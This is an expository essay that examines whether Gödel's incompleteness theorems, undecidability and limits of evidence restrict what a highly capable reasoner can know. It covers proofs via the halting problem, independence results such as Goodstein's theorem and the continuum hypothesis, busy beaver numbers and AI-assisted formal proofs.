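# Do formal incompleteness and unverifiable data limit what a highly capable reasoner can know?

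## What a limit on knowledge is, and which reasoners are in question

A reasoner's knowledge is limited if there is something it could not find out, however long and well it thought. A reasoner here is any agent, human or machine, that draws conclusions from premises and data. Three such limits recur in logic and in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical questions open. A reasoner that learns from data can never trace all of the data to their origin. A reasoner that thinks about its own beliefs encounters statements that may well be true but that it, in particular, cannot know. These limits seem to hold for minds of any strength, so writers on artificial intelligence cite them, especially Gödel's theorems, as limits on what even a superintelligent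 machine could know.

In a typical case, The Indian Express asked in an editorial of November 2026 what limits, if any, a superintelligence would have, and answered, "Perhaps there is a limit". It cited Gödel's proof that no consistent formal system that can model basic arithmetic can prove all the truths of arithmetic, or prove its own consistency. It answered the obvious objection, that language models run on statistics and not on formal logic, by saying that probability and statistics "are themselves formal systems". The blogger queelius (2025) was blunter, concluding in *Why Artificial Superintelligence Can't Escape the Void* that no artificial superintelligence could prove all the truths of mathematics, or even all the truths about its own code. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, in *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence"), drew a similar conclusion from Alan Turing's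 1936 proof that no single algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

The editorial states the theorem correctly. The problem is in its step from formal systems to a superintelligence, and judging that step requires knowing what a formal system is.

### Formal systems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference, specified so that a program can check whether a supposed proof is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* includes this requirement in its definition, and Gödel's results depend on it. Without it, one could declare every truth of arithmetic an axiom. The resulting system would prove all of those truths, but nobody could use it because nobody could tell which statements were its axioms. The two standard examples of formal systems are PA (Peano arithmetic), for whole numbers, and ZFC, the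 usual axioms for set theory, which suffice for all ordinary mathematics.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. By elementary logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement, which makes it useless. Even good logicians have devised inconsistent systems. Raatikainen, in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, recalls that Willard Quine ended a 1940 book with a proof of Gödel's theorem for his own new system, and that Barkley Rosser later showed the system was inconsistent.

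A system is sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, if a consistent system cannot prove a particular truth, adding the denial of that truth as an axiom produces a system that is still consistent but proves something false.

A system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. A statement for which it proves neither is independent of the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complete systems include the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition alone, Euclidean geometry, and the elementary theory of the real numbers with both addition and multiplication. elDiarioAR's *La IA revela los descubrimientos ocultos en los cuadernos* therefore overstates incompleteness when it attributes unprovable truths to all mathematical systems.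 The same examples undermine the Indian Express's reply about statistics, because being a formal system is not enough to make something incomplete. The system must also contain a certain amount of whole-number arithmetic.

Finally, a task is computable if a program that always finishes can carry it out. Checking a proof in PA is computable, but deciding whether a statement has a proof in PA is not. A program can search through all possible proofs in order and will find a proof of the statement if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends. No program can always finish with the right answer for every statement.

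The editorial's reply has a second gap. A language model calculates with probabilities without deriving theorems from the axioms of probability theory. To apply Gödel's theorem to a machine, one has to treat all the statements it would ever assert as the theorems of one system and assume that they never lead to a contradiction, because the theorem doesn't cover inconsistent systems.

### Four claims that pass for one

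With these terms, the statement that Gödel limits what a superintelligence can know turns out to cover four claims of very different strength:

- Some truths have no proof in a given formal system.
- A given reasoner cannot know some truths.
- No reasoner at all can know some truths.
- Nobody can know anything with certainty.

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are about what particular formal systems can prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misunderstanding to think that Gödel found truths nobody can prove, because a statement is provable or unprovable only relative to a system. If one system can't prove a statement, another can prove it trivially by having it as an axiom. But a truth that even ZFC can't prove is a more serious matter, because mathematicians have no further methods that they would all regard as unproblematic.

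Turning this into a limit on a particular reasoner requires the extra premise that everything the reasoner will ever conclude comes from one formal system. A mathematician who works in PA may come to accept new axioms, and so may a machine. A defender of the Indian Express can answer that the machine's way of choosing new axioms is itself a program, so all its conclusions still come from one larger system. This answer is persuasive for a machine that works alone, from a fixed start, and never contradicts itself, but less so for one that takes in data or advice from outside, because its starting program then no longer determines what it will accept.

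In a 1951 lecture, Gödel considered whether some truths are beyond everyone's reach. He concluded from his theorems that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about equations in whole numbers that no humanly conceivable proof can settle. He considered this disjunction a mathematical fact, but the theorems do not determine which alternative holds. Gödel believed that the mind does surpass every machine. Raatikainen points out that his reason was a philosophical conviction that human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. Someone with a humbler view of human reason can accept that some problems are unsolvable.

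The claim about certainty is the furthest from what Gödel proved. How sure anyone can be that a system is consistent varies greatly between systems. For elementary arithmetic, Raatikainen finds the evidence so overwhelming that one might even call its consistency mathematically certain. For set theory with some very large infinite sets added, the only evidence is that the idea seems coherent and that nobody has yet derived a contradiction. Gödel's theorems do not remove that difference. It is also odd to offer a mathematical proof as the reason why no proof gives certainty. Fallibilism, the view that well-supported beliefs can still be false, needs other support.

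### Truth, proof, knowledge and credence

The four claims are easy to confuse because truth, proof, knowledge and credence are easy to confuse. A statement is true if things are as it describes, whether or not anyone is aware of it. A proof is a derivation of the statement in some system. Philosophers dispute the exact definition of knowledge, but most agree that a person knows something only if it is true and they believe it on good grounds. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability from 0 to 1.

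The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, shows how these can differ. It concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, but it is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers that anyone with a calculator can test. The hypothesis is true exactly if, for every positive whole number n, the sum of n's divisors is at most the bound H + e^H × ln H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, just under the bound of about 28.3.

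Either every whole number passes the test or some number fails, and this was already true in 1859. Testing more numbers can raise a mathematician's credence in the hypothesis, but no run of successes proves it, since a later number might fail. So for more than a century and a half the hypothesis had a truth value but no known proof, and people still held credences about it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a program check each step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes it as far too long for any human to check. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof as correct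 after running several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a record of his own checks, which showed that the main theorems depend on no unproved assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

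Whether anyone knows that the hypothesis is true depends partly on what knowing a theorem requires. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". On 22 November, unwire.hk reported, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved; the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Perhaps nobody knows this theorem if knowing it requires having followed its proof, but that requirement seems too strict, because people know many things through instruments they could not build or repair, and a proof checker is an instrument. Knowledge gained this way is only as good as the checker, and Lean has had bugs. But, as Hindustan Times explains, programmers have written Lean's core in several languages,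 and a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another. This is a reason for very high credence in the proof, but a different kind of reason from the proof itself.

### How evidence moves a credence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a credence. It is simplest in terms of odds. A credence p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so that a credence of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is then:

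new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises credence in the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

For example, the logician Jan von Plato and his team at the University of Helsinki used Claude to work through 16 of Gödel's notebooks, and Claude listed 663 theorems for which Gödel had a proof, a sketch or an idea. UA.News' *AI helped uncover hundreds of unknown theorems in Gödel's notes*, which follows a report in The Guardian, says that when these were checked by program, about 400 held as stated, about 200 needed clearer wording or further assumptions, and about 50 were false. The odds that a statement picked at random from the list is false are therefore about 50 to 600, or 1 to 12, which gives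 a credence of 0.08.

UA.News' *AI has deciphered 1,000 pages of mathematician Kurt Gödel's notes* reports that Gödel sometimes wrote "falsch" (false) in the margin beside such passages. Suppose, for illustration, that he marked half of the false statements and one in a hundred of the others. A mark then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, which raises the credence that the statement is false from 0.08 to about 0.81 (odds of 50 to 12). A clean margin is weaker evidence, with a ratio of 0.5 / 0.99, and lowers the credence from 0.08 to about 0.04. A reader has good reason to change their credence in either case, even though neither margin proves anything about the statement.

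### What a highly capable reasoner has, and what it lacks

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how much ability they assume. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, allow arbitrarily large computing power and memory, subject to the laws of physics. Hector Zenil of King's College London, in an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), requires a system to be flawless at picking out the key features of data and making predictions "where predictions are possible". Under both definitions, there may be things the system cannot find out.

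A highly capable reasoner can have any finite amount of speed, memory and skill, but not infinite computation. It might read 17 million lines of Lean in an hour, remember all of them, and find proofs that no human would find. A reasoner that could check every whole number and then report the result would settle the Riemann Hypothesis without a proof. But a reasoner with finite speed, however fast, has checked only finitely many numbers at any moment, and for the rest it needs a proof or has to rely on a credence.

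A highly capable reasoner also has no direct access to truth, meaning an ability to see that a statement holds without deriving it or gathering evidence for it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed something like this ability for humans in 1961. He argued that for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine cannot produce as true but that we can see is true. But the formula is true only if the machine's system is consistent, and people cannot just see that a system is consistent. Raatikainen lists six distinguished logicians, including Gottlob Frege and Alonzo Church, who proposed systems that turned out to be inconsistent. A passage from the logician Torkel Franzén, which Rekveld quotes in *more gödel*, shows how much a person would have to see. Adding Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, to PA as an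 axiom gives a system that is consistent exactly if the conjecture is true, because PA could verify any counterexample by calculation. Anyone who could see at a glance that this system is consistent would therefore have settled the conjecture. The limits apply to both humans and machines.

Prediction also faces obstacles unrelated to self-reference or proof. One is chaos, which Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, treats as a separate limit from incompleteness. Heninger and Johnson give the example of the weather, where small measurement errors grow so fast that detailed forecasts are useless after about ten days. Computing also requires energy, time and memory, and Raye's *Universal Limits on Intelligence* lists physical bounds on all three.

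## How Gödel's first theorem leaves truths unproved

More energy, time or memory would ease the physical limits on computing, but none of them would make an incomplete system complete. Gödel's first theorem limits what follows from a given set of axioms, however long anyone spends deriving consequences from them. Its usual modern form comes from Barkley Rosser, who in 1936 found a way to drop one of Gödel's assumptions. The theorem applies to any system that meets three conditions:

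- The system is consistent.
- A program can list its axioms one after another, even if there are infinitely many.
- The system contains enough arithmetic.

For every such system, some statement in the system's own language is independent of it.

A system needs very little arithmetic for Gödel's first theorem to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication are enough. These axioms form Robinson arithmetic, which proves every correct sum and product of particular numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5, but cannot prove that x + y always equals y + x. ZFC is about sets, but it also meets the requirement because mathematicians can translate arithmetic into its language.

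The theorem needs all of its conditions. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it is trivially complete. The set of all true statements of arithmetic is consistent and complete, but no program can list it. Some systems with less arithmetic are also complete.

### A sentence equivalent to its own unprovability

Gödel's proof begins by giving every formula and every proof a number. This idea was new in 1931 but is familiar now, since computers store every text file as a long binary number. Checking whether number p encodes a proof of the statement with number s is then a calculation with whole numbers, and even Robinson arithmetic can carry out any such calculation. "Statement s is provable" becomes the arithmetical claim, written Prov(s), that some number p encodes a proof of s.

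Gödel then constructed a sentence G that is equivalent to the claim that G has no proof. He did this by putting a formula's own number into the formula. Let sub(n) be the number of the sentence obtained by taking formula number n, which contains a variable x, and replacing x with n. The formula "not Prov(sub(x))" has some number m. Replacing x with m in this formula gives the sentence G, "not Prov(sub(m))". By definition, sub(m) is the number of the sentence obtained by replacing x with m in formula m, so it is the number of G. Therefore G is true if and only if G is not provable, and the system can prove this equivalence.

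G is a very long statement about whole numbers. Its construction guarantees only that G and the claim that G is unprovable are either both true or both false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore cautions against taking too literally the popular description of G as a sentence that says "I am not provable".

Suppose the system proved G. The proof would have a number, and the system could check by calculation that this number encodes a proof of G, so it would prove Prov(G). But from G it would also prove "not Prov(G)", which is a contradiction. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G. Since G is equivalent to the claim that no such proof exists, G is true.

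It is harder to show that the system cannot refute G. If it refuted G, it would prove that some number encodes a proof of G, while also proving for each particular number (0, 1, 2 and so on) that it does not encode one. Such a system would be unsound but not necessarily inconsistent, so Gödel had to exclude this case with an extra assumption. It is enough to assume that the system is 1-consistent, which means roughly that whenever it proves that a number with some checkable property exists, such a number does exist.

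Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence, R, which is equivalent to "for every proof of R, there is a shorter disproof of R". Scott Aaronson, in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, explains why this helps. If the system proves R, it also proves that R has a disproof shorter than that proof. Only finitely many strings are that short, so the system can check them all. If one of them is a disproof, the system has both proved and refuted R. If none is, the system proves that too, contradicting its earlier result that a shorter disproof exists. If the system refutes R, it proves that R has a proof no longer than the refutation, and a similar finite search leads to a contradiction either way. A consistent system therefore neither proves nor refutes R.

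Since G is true only if the system is consistent, Raatikainen concludes that people have exactly as much reason to believe G as to believe that the system is consistent. The system Quine published in 1940 was inconsistent, so its version of G was false, even though the system proved it.

A truth about the whole numbers can fail to follow from true axioms about them, because a statement follows from axioms only if it holds in every structure that satisfies those axioms. The whole numbers are not the only structure that satisfies the axioms of PA. Other structures contain all the whole numbers followed by infinitely large "numbers". In some of these structures, one of the extra elements satisfies the formula for encoding a proof of G, so G is false there. G therefore does not follow from the axioms, even though it is true of the ordinary whole numbers.

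### The proof from the halting problem

A different proof uses programs instead of a specially built sentence. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual argument that no program can do this. If some program H could, a programmer could write a program Q that takes any program P and uses H to check whether P would stop when given its own code. Q then loops forever if P would stop, and stops if P would run forever. When given its own code, Q would therefore stop exactly if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

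Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell whether any given program will ever print a given symbol. This problem is easy to convert into the halting problem, and writers usually credit his paper with proving the halting problem undecidable. But Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not appear in the paper and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958.

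The result concerns a single method that works for all programs. Poonen (2012) notes in *Undecidable problems* that no single yes-or-no question can be undecidable in this sense, because either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody can tell which.

Aaronson teaches a short proof of incompleteness. Suppose a system were sound and complete and could describe programs. A computer could then find out whether any given program stops by searching through all possible proofs until it found one that the program stops or one that it runs forever. The search would always end because the system is complete, and the answer would be true because the system is sound. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such system exists. Any sound system leaves infinitely many of these questions open. If there were only finitely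 many, Poonen observes, a programmer could put their answers in a table, and the method would again solve the halting problem.

The truths that the system misses are all about programs that never stop, because if a program does stop, running it until it stops amounts to a proof. *Turing Machines and Godel's Theorems* (2003), a blog post, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two sets of programs. One set contains the programs that do not accept their own code as input, and no program can list it. The other contains the programs that ZFC proves do not accept their own code, and a program can list it by searching through proofs. The sets must therefore differ, and if ZFC is sound, they differ only in programs that do not accept their own code although ZFC cannot prove it.

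This version assumes soundness, which is a stronger assumption than Rosser needed. Aaronson avoids this stronger assumption by using what he calls the consistent guessing problem. A program accepts if it stops with the answer yes and rejects if it stops with the answer no. The task is to guess "accepts" for every program that accepts and "rejects" for every program that rejects. Either guess is allowed for a program that runs forever, but the guesser must always give one.

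No program can do consistent guessing, which means always answering whether a given program accepts, and being right whenever that program stops. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program that takes any program P, gets a guess about what P does when run on its own code, and does the opposite. This new program always stops, so when it runs on its own code, the guess about it has to be right, but it does the opposite of the guess. A complete and consistent system would nevertheless make consistent guessing possible, because a computer could search for a proof or a disproof of "P accepts" and guess accordingly. It would be right about every program that stops, because the system can verify the run by calculation, and a consistent system does not also prove the opposite.

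Kleene's 1967 textbook contains essentially the same argument. *Gödel’s Theorem Without Tears* (Kirst and Peters, 2023) gives a version checked with the proof assistant Coq. The general argument takes about 200 lines, and applying it to Robinson arithmetic takes roughly 2,500 more on top of existing libraries.

### Equations with no solution and no proof of it

The theorem affects school algebra as well as statements about programs and proofs. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with integer coefficients for which only integer solutions count. For example, x² + y² = 2 has four solutions, in which x and y are each 1 or −1, and x² + y² = 3 has none.

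In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to determine whether any given equation of this kind has a solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists, after Julia Robinson, Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam had done much of the work. Their combined results show that for every program there is an equation that has a solution if and only if the program stops, so a method for equations would also solve the halting problem.

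This leads to a version of Gödel's theorem about equations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states for 1-consistent systems. For any such system with enough arithmetic, some equations have no solution, but the system cannot prove that they have none. To see why, suppose a sound system could prove, for every equation without a solution, that it has none. A computer could then alternate between trying numbers in the equation and searching the system's proofs. One search would always succeed, and this would be the method Hilbert wanted.

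Poonen applies this to ZFC. If ZFC is consistent and proves only truths about whole numbers, there is a particular equation for which ZFC can prove neither that a solution exists nor that none does. The equation has no solution, because if it had one, substituting those numbers would prove that a solution exists. This reasoning is not a proof in ZFC, because it assumes that ZFC is consistent and right about whole numbers, and by Gödel's second theorem ZFC cannot prove that assumption unless it is inconsistent.

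The same reasoning applies to any claim that every whole number passes a test a program can carry out. The Riemann Hypothesis is such a claim when stated in terms of sums of divisors. If it were false, some number would fail the test, and PA could refute the hypothesis by calculation. A proof that the hypothesis is independent of PA would therefore also show that it is true.

The equations that give rise to unprovable truths are large. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) calls writing out the equation for ZFC a difficult problem. *Diophantine Equations over Z* (2025) proves that Hilbert's method is already impossible for a class of equations with 11 unknowns. For simpler equations, *A Formal Proof of Complexity Bounds on Diophantine Equations* (2025) reports that methods exist when there is only one unknown or when the degree is at most 2, meaning that no term multiplies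 more than two unknowns together. Whether a method exists for degree 3 is unknown, and the question is largely open for equations with between 2 and 10 unknowns.

### Which questions escape

All these proofs require a system that can describe what a program does. *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem*, a university handout, explains how addition and multiplication make this possible. For any program and input, there is a formula that some whole number satisfies if and only if the program accepts the input. The formula uses only +, × and the basic vocabulary of logic, and the number encodes the program's state when it accepts.

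Addition alone is not enough for Gödel's theorem to apply. A formula that uses only addition can define only sets that from some point on repeat at regular intervals, such as the even numbers or all numbers above 100. The gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on keep growing, so no such formula can define even the squares, let alone describe the run of a program. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with only addition is complete. A computer can therefore decide any statement in it by listing the system's theorems until either the statement or its negation appears.

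The theory of the real numbers has both addition and multiplication, yet Alfred Tarski proved it complete. Gödel's theorem does not apply because the theory's language cannot define the whole numbers among the reals. A formula with one variable picks out a finite collection of points and intervals, but the whole numbers are infinitely many separate points. Tarski's method removes the phrase "there is a number" step by step. For example, "there is a real number x such that x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0, which can be checked by calculation for given b and c. Adding the sine function to the language would bring incompleteness back, because sine is zero exactly at the multiples of π, and this can be used to define the whole numbers.

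Questions about finitely many cases escape incompleteness for a simpler reason, which is that a program can check every case. Whether White can force a win in chess is one such question. Another is whether a computer with a fixed amount of memory and no input will ever stop. If its state fits into n bits, it has 2ⁿ possible states, so within 2ⁿ steps it either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats forever. With only 300 bits, there are more possible states than atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could do the check by brute force, but not because of incompleteness.

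### When a reasoner meets the conditions

The theorem can apply to a reasoner even if, like most reasoners, it does not look much like an axiom system. The definition of a formal system in Kirst and Peters requires a collection of sentences, a way of negating them, and a set of "provable" sentences that a program can list and that never includes both a sentence and its negation. It does not require axioms or rules of inference, so the provable set could be everything that a certain reasoner will ever assert. The theorem then applies if a program can list the reasoner's assertions and the reasoner is consistent, never takes an assertion back, and can do elementary arithmetic.

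No computer can eventually answer "accepts" or "does not accept" about every program, never change an answer, and always be right about programs that stop. Such a computer would solve the consistent guessing problem, which no computer can solve. So a computer that never changes its answers must either leave some of these questions open forever or make mistakes about some programs that stop, even though one could find out what those programs do by waiting.

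A physical computer that works from a fixed start meets the theorem's condition that a program can list its statements, since whatever it prints is the output of a program. Randomness makes little difference, because a program can work through the possible coin tosses and list every statement that a randomised machine will assert with a probability above one half. An actual computer breaks down after printing finitely many statements, and a finite list obviously omits some truths. The theorem is informative because it also applies to an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory.

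A computer can also do elementary arithmetic, but like a person, it may contradict itself, and then the theorem does not apply to it. It may also withdraw assertions. A list of everything it has ever asserted would then include its abandoned mistakes, and there may be no program that lists only the statements it will finally stand by, so the theorem may not apply in this case either. Contradiction is the worse way to escape the theorem, because a reasoner that contradicts itself has asserted something false, while withdrawing a statement can correct an error.

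Running on statistics does not exempt neural networks from the theorem, and there is a better reason for this than the one The Indian Express gave. A trained network is a large collection of numbers and a program that multiplies and adds them, so its assertions are as easy to list as those of any other program, even though the numbers came from training on data and the outputs are probabilities. A network can fall outside the theorem if it contradicts itself or changes its answers, and a theorem-proving program with a bug may fall outside it for the same reason.

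Gödel's theorem is simpler to apply to a network whose results must pass a proof checker. Lean accepts only what follows from the axioms in use, so everything that Claude or any other model could ever prove from Lean's standard axioms belongs to one formal system. If that system is consistent, Gödel's theorem applies to it, however the network works internally. A better network will find more proofs, and find them sooner, but it cannot prove a statement that has no proof in that system.

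### What the theorem leaves untouched

Where the theorem applies, it shows that some statements have no proof in the system, but it gives no reason to doubt the statements that do. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes remained valid after Gödel published the theorem in 1931. Anyone who doubts a proved statement has to doubt the axioms, the rules or the checking of the proof. The first theorem cannot show that the axioms are suspect, because it assumes they are consistent.

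The theorem also concerns only deduction from axioms. The notebook page *Gödel's Theorem* objects to treating it as a profound limit on science, since people have many other sources of knowledge and such deduction is not very common even in the sciences. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug works runs a trial, and the result does not depend on whether ZFC can settle every equation in 11 unknowns.

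## Adding stronger axioms, and where that stops

A reasoner that cannot settle a statement from its present axioms can adopt stronger ones. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) distinguishes two kinds of undecidability. A statement is relatively undecidable if it is independent of some given system, and absolutely undecidable if an idealised human mind could neither prove nor refute it by any method. Gödel's first theorem provides a relatively undecidable statement for every system that meets its conditions, but no example of an absolutely undecidable one. Gödel pointed out that one can always move to a higher system that decides the statement, although other statements then remain undecided.

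### Goodstein's theorem and the continuum hypothesis

Goodstein's theorem is about sequences of whole numbers. To start from 4, we write it in powers of 2, as 2². We then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1, which gives 3³ − 1 = 26. Next, we write 26 in powers of 3, as 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2, replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, which gives 41. The next terms are 60 and 83. (We also write any exponent larger than the base in powers of that base.) The sequence that starts from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one that starts from 4 grows for an extremely long time, but Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually falls to 0. The number of steps this takes from 4 has more than 121 million digits.

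The proof uses ordinals, which continue counting past all the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω² and ω^ω. Replacing the base with ω in each term turns 4, 26 and 41 into ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 and ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base from 3 to 4 leaves the ordinal unchanged, but subtracting 1 makes it smaller. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the sequence must reach 0, however large its numbers become.

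PA can prove that the sequence from any particular number reaches 0, because this is a finite calculation. But Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove it for all starting numbers at once. The obstacle is the induction along ordinals that the general proof uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerhard Gentzen showed around 1935 that this kind of induction is enough to prove PA consistent, which PA itself cannot do if it is consistent. The encyclopedia adds that even mathematicians who distrust full set theory can accept this form of induction. So hardly anyone doubts Goodstein's theorem, even though it is independent of PA.

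Mathematicians have also used stronger axioms to settle whether the projective sets, a family of sets of real numbers with fairly simple definitions, all have a well-defined length. Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that neither answer can be proved from ZFC. In the late 1980s Hugh Woodin, Donald Martin and John Steel proved that all projective sets have a well-defined length, provided that certain extremely large infinite sets exist. The axiom that these large sets exist is more controversial than induction along ordinals, but many set theorists find it plausible.

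The continuum hypothesis is a harder case. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, although there are infinitely many of both, and he conjectured that no set has a size in between. If ZFC is consistent, it can neither refute this conjecture, as Gödel showed in 1938, nor prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963. The large infinite sets that settled the question about length are compatible with either answer. According to the encyclopedia, there is no indication whether the hypothesis is true, false or without any truth value.

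Adding either the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC gives a consistent system if ZFC is consistent, but we lack a reason to accept either one. If the Riemann Hypothesis were independent of PA, that would be a reason to accept it, because a calculation could find a counterexample if one existed. This reasoning doesn't apply to the continuum hypothesis, because no calculation could produce a counterexample to it. If the continuum hypothesis has no truth value, then failing to settle it is not a gap in anyone's knowledge. If it does have one, it may be absolutely undecidable, or mathematicians may find a convincing axiom that settles it.

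### Busy beaver numbers

Both examples involve infinite objects or very fast growth. Using the busy beaver numbers, we can ask how simple a program can be if ZFC cannot determine whether it stops.

The programs are Turing machines that read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape, one square at a time. A machine has a fixed number of states, and each state has one instruction to follow if the machine reads a 0 and another if it reads a 1. For example, Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits* gives the instruction to replace a 0 with a 1, move one step to the right and go to state C. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take before stopping when it starts on a tape of 0s. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

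No program can calculate S(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem. Anyone who knew S(n) could run an n-state machine for that many steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it would never stop. Mathematicians can still prove some individual values of S(n).

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this number is S(5), someone had to show that every other five-state machine either stops within that many steps or never stops. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever do it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration, made up mostly of people without academic positions, completed the proof in 2024.

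There are almost 17 trillion five-state machines, but many differ only in instructions that they never reach. The proof therefore specifies an instruction only when a machine reaches it, which leaves 181,385,789 machines to examine. *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) reports that running the machines and looking for loops was enough to decide 175,373,810 of them. Other general methods decided all but 13 of the rest, and each of those 13 needed its own proof. One of them runs chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters a loop.

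The proof assistant Coq checked all of this, including that the list omits no machine. The check takes about ten hours on a standard laptop, according to Busy Beaver Challenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870*. In July 2026 contributors finished translating the proof into Lean, much of it with Claude's help, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). The result is therefore unlikely to be due to an error in Coq.

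S(6) is far larger. One known six-state machine stops only after more steps than a tower of exponents 2^2^2^… whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. In July 2026 there were still 1,064 six-state machines that nobody had proved either stop or run forever. One of them, Antihydra, almost certainly never stops, but Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* explains that proving this is closely related to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem. This suggests that S(6) is hard to find, but nobody has shown that it is independent of ZFC.

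### Where ZFC stops

For larger machines, ZFC provably cannot determine the busy beaver number. Suppose an n-state machine M goes through all possible proofs in ZFC and stops only if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, M runs forever. Suppose also that ZFC could prove that S(n) equals some number k. ZFC could then prove by calculation that M is still running after k steps. Since no n-state machine stops after more than k steps, ZFC could prove that M never stops, and therefore that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent ZFC cannot prove this. So ZFC cannot prove the value of S(n), or of the busy beaver number for any larger number of states.

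The argument works for any n for which someone can build such a machine, and people have built smaller and smaller ones. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* keeps a record of them, though it warns that no authoritative history exists. These are the main entries:

| States | Date | Found by | AI assistance credited | Formal verification listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | None | None |
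| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | None | None |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | None | None |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | None | None |
| 432 | 19 August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | None | None |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | None | None |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira | ChatGPT for the machine, Claude for the formal proof | Yes, in Rocq |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer | ChatGPT for the machine, GPT and Claude for the formal proof | Yes, in Rocq |
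| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Claude for the formal proof | Yes, in Rocq |

Rocq is the new name of Coq. Formal verification helps here because a table of several hundred instructions is hard to check by eye, and one wrong instruction could make a machine run forever for a reason unrelated to ZFC. The older entries rest on weaker evidence. The 7,910-state machine searches for a counterexample to a statement by Harvey Friedman, not for a contradiction in ZFC, and Friedman has not published his proof that the statement is independent. According to Aaronson's *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, the 748-state machine had no careful write-up until Riebel's 2023 bachelor's thesis.

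Some of the reduction came from better compilers, and some from simpler axioms. Dropping the axiom of choice, which turns ZFC into ZF, does not change which machines the system can prove never stop. Wade's 432-state machine also omits the axiom of regularity, because ZF is consistent if and only if it is consistent without regularity.

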